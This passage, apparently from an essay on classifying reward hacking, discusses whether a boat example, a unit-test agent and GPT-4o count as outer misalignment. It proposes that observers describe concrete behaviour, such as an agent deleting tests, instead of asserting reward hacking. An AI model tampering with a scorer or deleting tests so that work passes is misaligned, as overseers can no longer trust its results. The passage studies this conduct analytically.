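The boat and the unit-test agent are cases of outer misalignment under every definition based on behaviour or its cause, as long as tampering means interfering with the scorer from outside the task. GPT-4o is also a case if OpenAI's stated wishes set the standard. For the released model, the choice of definition matters less than the missing facts about its training. A developer could settle most such cases by searching its training transcripts for the behaviour and checking whether it was rewarded, as Anthropic did. Customers and outside researchers usually can't do this, so they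 would do better to report what the model did, such as deleting the tests, than to claim that it hacked its reward.
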